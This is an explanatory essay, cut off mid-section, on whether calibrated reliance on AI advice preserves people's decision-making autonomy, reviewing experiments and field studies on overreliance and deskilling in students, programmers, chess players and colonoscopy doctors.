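# Does calibrated reliance on AI preserve people's decision-making autonomy in the long run?

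## What calibrated reliance and long-run autonomy mean

Calibrated reliance, which many researchers call appropriate reliance, means accepting an AI system's advice when that advice is correct, or at least better than the person's own answer would be, and rejecting it otherwise. Researchers in human-computer interaction use it as a standard for testing interfaces, and it is a design goal for tools that advise doctors, judges and financial staff.

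The standard of calibrated reliance applies to one decision at a time. Decision-making autonomy, the capacity to make competent decisions in some domain by one's own values, describes a person over years. Someone who consults an AI every working day makes thousands of decisions with it. Those decisions may change what the person can do alone, how far ahead they look, and whether they could stop using the AI if they wanted to.

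### The standard for a single decision

*Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao's talk on lessons from human-computer interaction research, presents the standard in its simplest form as the following two-by-two table.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate non-reliance |

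Experimenters measure overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that people reject. Then they test whether a new feature, such as a display of the AI's confidence, lowers either rate.

Plain agreement rates give the same score to a doctor who had already spotted the tumour and a colleague who would have missed it without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simple table and another ten used a finer measure, in which people answer first, see the AI's answer, and then may revise their own. Researchers count how often someone who began wrong switches to the AI's right answer, and how often someone who began right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis also argue that accepting everything a highly accurate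 AI says is not appropriate reliance, because such users "are merely complying with the system". Most of the experiments score each interaction separately, and few follow how a person's reliance changes over time. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so hardly any could have observed professionals losing skill.

Reliance is what a person does, which an observer can record, while trust is the person's belief about how dependable the AI is. The two usually go together, but a nurse may trust a diagnostic tool and have no time to open it, and a clerk may use a tool he distrusts because the queue is long. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure both in largely the same way in experiments, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI.

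Research on calibrated reliance began in cockpits and control rooms. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) traces the idea to the 1980s, when users of early computer decision aids tended to follow advice even where it was clearly wrong. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who still have to work with it.

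Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, then gave the standard much of its present form. They considered both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See wanted calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and resolution, which requires trust to rise and fall with the automation's capability from one situation to the next. Misuse and disuse remain as the table's two error cells, but abuse has no cell because a manager or designer commits it before the operator faces any decision.

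The table also works only if there is a right answer. Liao's counterexample is a cover letter that a job seeker writes with a language model. The applicant wants it to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be factual, and rival applicants want a fair contest, so nobody can say in general whether the output was "good". With AI companions, chatbots that people turn to for friendship or comfort, the problem is often not a wrong output. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) therefore defines overreliance on companions by the quality of the use. Reliance becomes overreliance once it is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, which means judging a pattern over time.

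### Overreliance and dependence

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from dependence ("overdependence" in the paper). Overreliance is a failure in a particular instance, as when a programmer accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite knowing enough to catch it. Dependence is a pattern in which a person keeps substituting the AI for their own judgement and learning. A dependent person no longer can, or no longer will, decide without it.

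They note that each can arise without the other. A lawyer who files one brief with invented citations has overrelied, even if they never do so again. A bookkeeper who accepts only correct entries for ten years has never overrelied, but may still be unable to close the accounts when the software is down. The bookkeeper is the hard case for calibrated reliance, because every one of those decisions counts as good in the table.

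Dependence is also harder to count. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that overreliance made up a sustained share of incidents over the past decade. The bookkeeper would not appear in such a database until the software failed, and perhaps not even then. Experts also don't always keep the terms separate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a definition of overreliance that includes "emotional or material dependence".

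Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it. Ibrahim and colleagues do not object to all deskilling. Calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic, but that skill is narrow, calculators are highly reliable, and the stakes are usually low. Language models, they argue, threaten a broad range of skills at once, including reasoning, writing and judgement. The models are not yet reliably correct in those areas. These skills are also foundational, since a person whose critical thinking decays gets worse at evaluating information, including what the AI tells them. As models improve, the concern about reliability weakens, but the concern about foundational skills remains and may grow, because people have reason to delegate more to a better model.

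### Autonomy within a domain

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives an account of autonomy that suits these cases. It concerns a person's autonomy within a particular area of skill, rather than across life as a whole. A doctor can lose some autonomy as a diagnostician and keep all of it as a parent. This kind of autonomy has two parts, which are competence, or the ability to make informed judgements in the area, and authentic values, which are the person's own and free of distortion or illegitimate outside influence.

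Competence can fail at the moment of a decision. Radiologists learn to see when a patient in an MRI scanner has stopped holding their breath, and they pause the scan. AI output rarely comes with a comparable sign, and a confident wrong answer can look just like a right one, so users have little basis for judging when to accept the output and when to stop and think. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a loss of competence in its own right. On their account, calibrated reliance is therefore part of autonomy, but how far it secures the other parts remains open.

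People can also lose competence gradually. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish cognitive deskilling, in which people lose the knowledge and practice behind a judgement, from metacognitive deskilling, in which they lose confidence in judgements they make without the AI. The distinction is useful because people who still have a skill but don't trust it will defer to the AI anyway. Workplace and laboratory studies provide some evidence of skill loss, though its quality is uneven.

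The argument about values is more tentative. Values change throughout life, and Buijsman and colleagues do not treat a change as suspect just because an AI contributed to it. They require that the person could in principle become aware of the change, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favored one side. The participants' posts leaned toward that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it agreed with their own view, and 30% when it went against it. The experiment covered one session on one topic, and Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize that such shifts accumulate over years. If they do, the two-by-two table is of little help, because an opinion on social media cannot be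 classed as a correct or incorrect output.

They also don't treat every loss of autonomy as a harm. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may produce better software with an AI than they ever did alone, giving up autonomy in one task to gain it in pursuing larger goals. They worry much more about people losing control of their decisions or values. But much of programming consists of decisions about what to build and which risks to accept, and so does most skilled work. One therefore has to judge case by case which losses are harmless.

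### Skill, decision horizon and the ability to exit

Three things can change cumulatively even when each individual decision looks fine. The most obvious is skill, which researchers measure as unaided performance, or how well a person does the task without the AI.

A person's decision horizon is how far ahead they look when weighing the consequences of a decision. A trainee focused on this afternoon's deadline will use an AI differently from one who expects to be the senior colleague in ten years, though both may be perfectly calibrated on the current task. Quick answers may also shorten this horizon by getting people used to considering only the task at hand.

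Ability to exit means being able to stop using an AI, or switch to another, without consequences too serious to accept. Skill is part of this, since a person who cannot do the work alone cannot easily stop using the AI, but employers and regulators matter as well. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It screens the patient's entire record of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence or even being prosecuted. A doctor may therefore see exactly where the system has gone wrong and still find it too risky to reject the output.

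### An example with numbers

Suppose a person faces 1,000 decisions of the same kind, each with several possible answers. Working alone, they get 80% right. The AI gets 95% right, and its mistakes are independent of theirs.

| Policy | Right answers out of 1,000 | Decisions the person makes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 800 | 1,000 |
| Override the AI in one case out of ten, at random | 935 | 100 |
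| Accept every AI answer | 950 | 0 |
| Override the AI exactly where it is wrong | 990 | 50 |

The bottom row is the ideal from the two-by-two table: the person accepts the 950 right answers, rejects the 50 wrong ones, and gets 80% of those 50 right by their own judgement. This requires knowing which 50 are wrong. If the person has no way of knowing, disagreeing with the AI will not help much to identify them, because the AI will be right and the person wrong in 190 cases, against 40 the other way round. An override is then more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse, so accepting everything is the most accurate policy available.

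A formula that Liao takes from earlier work on modelling reliance gives the same result. Let *P*ₘ be the probability that the model is right, *P*ₕ the probability that the human is right, *R* the reward for a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Relying on the AI has an expected value of *P*ₘ*R* − (1 − *P*ₘ)*L*, and not relying on it has an expected value of *P*ₕ*R* − (1 − *P*ₕ)*L*. The difference is (*P*ₘ − *P*ₕ)(*R* + *L*), which in the example is 0.15 × (*R* + *L*). It is positive whatever the stakes and grows as they rise. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its benchmark the best possible combination of what the human and the AI each know. In this example nothing shows when the AI is wrong, so the best combination is the AI alone.

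Whether the person who accepts everything is calibrated depends on the definition. In Lee and See's terms, their trust is perfectly calibrated, because they believe the AI is right 95% of the time and it is, but their trust has no resolution. By the two-by-two table, they overrely 50 times. Raees and Papangelis would call their behavior compliance. Yet no other policy open to this person gets more answers right, so it would be odd to blame them for choosing it.

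It also leaves them no practice. Better calibration helps only a little, since even someone who spots every error of an AI that is right 95% of the time decides only 50 cases out of 1,000 alone, or ten if the AI is right 99% of the time. The formula treats the person's own accuracy, *P*ₕ, as fixed. If it drops from 80% to 70% after some years without practice, the person following the AI still gets 950 right, so the results don't show the drop, and the case for relying on the AI becomes stronger.

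People can avoid this by working out their own answer before looking at the AI's. Doing so doesn't reduce accuracy, but it takes time, and saving time is much of the reason for using an AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, a step that ordinary users can skip. The way work is organized can also require people to reach their own answer. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of breast cancer screening by Dembrower and colleagues in which one radiologist and one AI read each scan independently, and the patient had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This screening was more efficient and more sensitive than the usual reading by two radiologists, and the remaining radiologist kept reading scans as before.

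### Two answers

One answer is that a person who relies on an AI this sensibly, decision after decision, remains autonomous in the domain because they keep choosing well. Deciding whose judgement to follow is itself a decision, and a competent one if the person follows the better source. If the AI gets worse, a calibrated person will notice and rely on it less. Losing a skill through disuse may matter little if the AI is always available, just as losing mental arithmetic mattered little, and the person can spend the time saved on things they care about more.

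The opposing answer is that calibration is not enough, because each good choice changes the person who makes it. People need some skill to notice that the AI has got worse, and they don't use that skill while the AI is good. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a mathematical study of repeated AI use, attributes the long-run risk not to AI assistance itself but to how two effects combine: people's reliance follows performance, and their skill depends on use. A person may also make each decision well in the short term, but would reject that short-term focus if they stepped back. And after years of good decisions, they may find that the supplier has changed the terms and that they cannot leave.

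Much of the disagreement is about facts. If people can still judge an AI's work long after losing the ability to do it themselves, the first answer is much stronger, and it is stronger still if the AI stays available on terms they can accept. Part of the disagreement is about values, since people may reasonably differ over which skills they mind losing.

### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

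The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of autonomy as a real concern supported by little evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines autonomy much as Buijsman and colleagues do, as involving authenticity and agency, with competence underpinning both. The ability to exit belongs under agency, which includes the opportunity and freedom to carry out one's choices.

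The evidence Bengio and colleagues give on decision-making is mostly about overreliance, apart from one clinical study of doctors' performance after months of AI support. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task, people were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. That correlation cannot show whether the tools weaken critical thinking or whether people who think less critically use them more, and they describe the research as nascent.

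They mostly list gaps in the research on long-run effects. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions with AI, little access to data on real use, and few studies that follow people over time, so it is hard to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. They call the idea that individual losses could add up to wider damage in society "highly speculative". The United Nations' scientific panel on AI did not address these gaps in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that July, which discusses dependency mainly in relation to AI companions.

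Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they list proposed remedies, including greater personal accountability for decisions, teaching people to use AI well, and "reliance drills" in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely on AI too much. They see an obstacle to any remedy that makes people work without the AI. People often delegate because it is convenient and practical, so making them work without it removes some of the benefit and goes against what users want. The person in the example above would object for the same reasons, and could also object that working without the AI makes their answers worse.

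## What correct AI answers do to later unaided work

Someone who accepts an AI's right answers gets less practice than someone who works the problems out. Researchers can measure the effect by taking the AI away and testing how people do without it. Many experiments have done this, but the AI in them often makes mistakes. If people do worse after using a fallible chatbot, they may have missed practice or picked up its errors. Better calibration would protect them from the errors but would not replace the missed practice.

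*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, two on fractions and one on reading. In the fraction experiments, the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, had the correct solution to every problem, and participants could get it by typing "answer?". Nobody could overrely on the assistant, because even a participant who copied every answer never accepted a wrong one. If these participants did worse later, the AI's errors could not be the reason.

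### The three experiments

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Liu and colleagues gave 191 of them the assistant, in a sidebar, for the first 12 problems. It then disappeared without warning, and they did the last three alone. The other 163, the control group, had no help. Anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution, so both groups could learn from their mistakes. Participants could also skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on how they did. Liu and colleagues took a skip as a sign that the person had chosen to give up.

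The table shows how people did on the last three problems, with the AI gone, in all three experiments.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solve rate, AI group | Solve rate, control group | Skip rate, AI group | Skip rate, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3: reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

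The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But the AI group had the assistant for those problems, so someone who could not add fractions could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. Removing the weakest members from only the control group would create a difference between the groups even if the AI had no effect.

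Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people to address this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers dropped those who got none right. Exclusions were now similar, at about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared when the AI group lost the assistant, so both groups lost something before the test. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and six is the better figure to quote from the fraction experiments. The gap was still statistically significant, and a similar one (0.78 against 0.85) remained among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

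The test also had only three problems, and one of them, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a problem from the practice stage. Some of the control group's advantage may therefore come from having solved that problem a few minutes earlier rather than from being better at fractions in general.

The reading experiment used questions in the style of the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants read two short texts and chose, for example, how the author of one would reply to the other. They answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three more alone. The AI group solved fewer of the last three and skipped more, and both differences were significant. This suggests that the effect is not limited to arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about the effect of correct answers, because the assistant could see the texts, the question and the answer options, but Liu and colleagues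 do not mention giving it the solution.

### Giving up

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so the measures of skipping and solving overlap. In each experiment, the gap in skipping is about half the size of the gap in solving. If the people who skipped problems could have solved them, up to half of the apparent loss of ability was a loss of willingness. Losing willingness also matters for autonomy, because people who are no longer willing to decide without the AI depend on it even if they are still able to.

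Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might stop trying. Seeing an assistant finish a problem in seconds may change how long people think problems should take, which makes working alone feel like more effort. People who never struggle through a problem also don't learn what they are capable of, and may give up on things they could have done. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure either. A more mundane explanation is that people were annoyed to lose the assistant's answers and had little reason to continue because they would be paid the same either way. The control group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but it contained only examples they had already seen, so they lost little.

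After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solve rate at test | Skip rate at test | Change in solve rate from the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Not at all | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 | +0.11 |
| Control group | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 | +0.01 |

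Participants chose whether to ask the assistant for answers or hints, and those who chose answers may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their test scores. The comparison therefore can't establish that answers harm people and hints don't. The 37 participants who ignored the assistant worked alone, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the problems against the control group's 77%. They were probably more able or more interested to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the easy problems did not differ significantly. Less interested people may likewise have been more inclined to ask for answers.

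The random assignment allows a rough estimate of the harm from taking answers. If neither using hints nor having an assistant and ignoring it did any harm, the whole six-point gap between the AI group and the control group comes from the 61% who took answers, and doing so lowered their performance by about ten points on average.

A defender of calibrated reliance could fairly object that these people used the AI badly, since the instructions described a study of learning and copying answers is a poor way to learn. But the usual standard doesn't count this as misuse, because it depends only on whether the output was right. A wider standard could count an answer as good only if accepting it leaves the person able to do the next problem. However, nobody can apply that test at the moment of the decision, and it is no longer a test of a single decision.

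### A tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a large randomised classroom trial that compared answers with hints among nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so the pupils had more reason to try than Liu's participants did.

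Classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had just their books and notes, while some also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, which would give the answer to anyone who asked. Others had a guided tutor built on the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution and pupils' common mistakes, and required it to give hints but never the full solution.

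Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than with books alone, and 127% higher with the guided tutor. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the group without AI. The average score was low, so the 17% difference was about five points out of 100. That is about 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in Liu's second experiment.

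In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues conclude that most of the harm to pupils' exam results came from copying the plain chatbot's answers rather than from learning its mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers put each of the 57 practice problems to the chatbot ten times and found it correct only 51% of the time, so by the usual standard, pupils who copied from it were overrelying about half the time. Pupils did worse on practice problems that the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about, but the researchers found no sign that they also did worse on the matching exam problems. Pupils were also no better at catching arithmetic slips, which they should have been able to spot, than at catching faulty reasoning, and the message they sent most often was a request for the answer.

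The trial alone cannot settle this, because the tutor differed from the plain chatbot both in having the right solutions and in not revealing them. In the fraction experiments, the assistant had the right solutions and revealed them, and people still did worse afterwards. Accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the tutor did no harm, though this compares American adults doing fractions with Turkish teenagers doing algebra and geometry.

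The tutor didn't help in the exam either. Pupils who more than doubled their practice scores learned about as much as pupils with a textbook, although they thought they had done better. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports a later trial in which every pupil had an AI tutor and an algorithm chose each next problem for some of them based on how they were doing. Choosing problems this way raised their exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with pupils who got the problems in a fixed order.

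### Learning a programming library

Adults learning something for their job might behave differently from teenagers in a maths lesson. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write full, correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

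Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, mainly because some people spent a long time writing questions, so on average the group learned less without saving much time. Everyone in the AI group finished, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

The largest gap was on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that people in the control group ran into and had to fix themselves. Programmers need debugging skills to tell when AI-written code is wrong, so accepting correct code may make it harder for them to reject incorrect code later.

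Shen and Tamkin also used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they worked. Twelve people mostly handed over the coding or the debugging, and their groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked about concepts or requested explanations, and their groups averaged 65% or more. Two of these let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, averaging 86%. Four others let the AI write the code and just pasted it in, averaging 39%. A record of accepted and rejected outputs would look almost the same for these last two groups. The groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so this evidence has the same weakness as the comparison of answers and hints in Liu's experiment. But it illustrates why counting good acceptances may miss what matters for learning.

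### From fifteen minutes to years

This evidence covers what people fail to learn or practise in a session of 15 to 90 minutes, but the worry about autonomy concerns effects over years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

The long-run effect depends on what caused the six-point gap after one session, so it can't be predicted by multiplying that gap by the number of sessions. If each session took off six points, someone who started at 77% would be unable to solve any fractions after 13 sessions, which is absurd. The control group had just done a dozen problems by hand, so part of its advantage may have come from being warmed up, which would wear off by the next morning. The effect of missed practice would last longer, but people could make it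 up by practising. A changed sense of how much effort is normal would be more serious, because each problem handed to the AI would make the next one feel harder to do alone.

Studies that waited longer before testing people disagree about whether a short period of AI use helps or harms later unaided work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 students, those allowed to use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The students who gained most had asked the AI to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 students, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

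Evidence from repeated use is more relevant to the long-run question. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week online training programme for 216 members of chess clubs, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Poulidis explains in *Research platform overview* that the program alerted all the players when they reached a critical position with a best move to find. One group could also ask to see the move, and they were right to follow it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the players who could ask improved by 30%, and those who got only the automatic alerts by 64%. The researchers write in INSEAD Knowledge that the players who could ask knew they were relying on the help too much, but still asked for more of it as the weeks went by. This suggests that people may not correct the problem even when they notice it. But both groups had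 some AI help, so the trial doesn't show whether the players who could ask learned less than they would have with none.

The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 secondary school students in a county in central China over 30 months, as the share using generative AI rose from almost nothing to about 80%. It compared the change in each student's results after they started using AI with the change over the same period among students who never started. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the time spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. Scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. This fall was small in the first month and took about six months to reach its full size. In the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years' material, the full losses of 24% and 18% respectively appeared only among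 students who had used AI for about two years.

If these figures are right, short experiments understate the harm. But nobody assigned students to use AI, and a student who loses interest in school might start copying homework and stop revising at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues answer that users and non-users had almost identical results beforehand, and that a fall this large hardly ever happened to a student who wasn't using AI. The dates when students started using AI come from their answers to a single survey in June 2025. At least some of these dates look doubtful, because some students say they began in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The direction of the effect is also more believable than its size. The time saved on homework was only 5–6% of a student's weekly study time, yet average exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, a huge amount in education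 research. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the students copied other schoolwork too and then got less out of lessons.

Strömberg and colleagues also found that AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams, which fits the idea that people lose out by skipping the work rather than by having AI. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. AI tools improved during those years, which could explain the smaller loss if wrong answers were the main problem. But students and teachers may also have adapted, as the researchers suggest, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

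*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different data, the records of a commercial learning platform over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Students spent less time on maths problems that AI could easily do for them, and learned less from them. Here too, the researchers did not assign AI use, and had to infer its effect from which problems AI could solve and whether students were supervised.

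All of these long studies are about people learning a skill. People who already have the skill may lose it more slowly, or hardly at all, but testing that requires evidence from people at work.

### What a long trial would have to measure

To settle the question, a trial would have to test people without the AI, because their results with it are misleading. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people's performance with AI overstated how well they later did alone, while people who hadn't asked for AI later did better than their earlier scores suggested. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who did better at a board game with the AI tended to do worse without it. People who had used the AI were also more satisfied with their unaided performance than people who had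 never had help, although they didn't reliably perform better. A long trial therefore can't rely on people's own assessments of how they are doing.

Tests of later unaided work would have to include new problems. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was removed, and a modest benefit for people with less education. But participants answered questions about a task right after completing it with the AI. The researchers call the effect carry-over rather than learning.

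Fan sets out most of the remaining requirements. Researchers would test people before the trial, again after a delay, and on problems they haven't seen. They would randomly assign each person full answers, hints, feedback on an attempt, or an evaluation of it. They would also record how people use the help, since someone can ask for hints and ignore them, or take an answer and study it. It would be good evidence of harm if people who get full answers do worse alone months later, and worse the more they use them. If people who keep doing the thinking do as well or better alone, and also save time, that would be evidence of benefit. Some AI companies already offer learning modes that give hints, but as of mid-2026 Fan had found no published test of whether they leave people more capable.

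Such a trial would have to be large. Fan advises planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting an effect of 0.2 with 80% power requires about 390 people in each group, and detecting 0.1 requires about 1,570. The trial would need more people to allow for dropouts and for participants who share a classroom.

To assess autonomy, researchers would also want to measure how persistent people are when skipping a problem has real consequences for them, and how long they take to recover after they lose the AI. Someone who is back to their old standard after a week of practice can still leave an AI service fairly easily, even if their first day without it goes badly.

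The hardest part of a long-term study may be keeping a control group away from AI. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, and the researchers moved to another platform where they could record participants' screens. Those sessions lasted only about an hour. Over a year, researchers could probably compare one kind of AI help with another but would struggle to compare AI with no AI.

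## Doctors, support staff and Go players working without AI

To find out whether experienced professionals lose skill, researchers need to observe them working without the AI they are used to. This happens when some clinics switch their AI off on certain days, when software outages leave support staff without theirs, and when professional Go players compete without the programs they train with.

### Colonoscopy in four Polish clinics

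In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate doesn't show how many adenomas the doctor missed, but higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

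At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the clinics were in a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

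The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

Budzyń and colleagues did not measure calibration. They studied days when the doctors worked without AI, and they had no record of which of the AI's marks the doctors accepted on other days or whether those marks were right. A doctor could have judged every mark correctly on days with AI and still have found fewer adenomas on days without it.

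Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was marking polyps. If they are right, the doctors could still find adenomas but no longer searched as hard. That habit is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma poses the same risk to the patient in either case.

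### Doubts about the Polish result

The clinics' patients changed at about the same time as the clinics introduced AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

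One of their figures adds to this suspicion. In the second period, the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points on average. Either the doctors had got so much worse that the AI couldn't restore their old rate, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because exposure to it had already weakened the doctors in the comparison groups. The second explanation is at least as plausible, and the difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance.

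The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

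Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, or how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Doctors who hurry this stage can miss adenomas. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, repeat another objection, that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weak because the average fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. But the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not fall at all. If the doctors were missing more, they were probably missing mostly small growths.

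In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but call it skill reallocation. With an AI detecting polyps, a doctor can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI off. Reallocation is possible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had got better at anything else. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

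### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori worked on both. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

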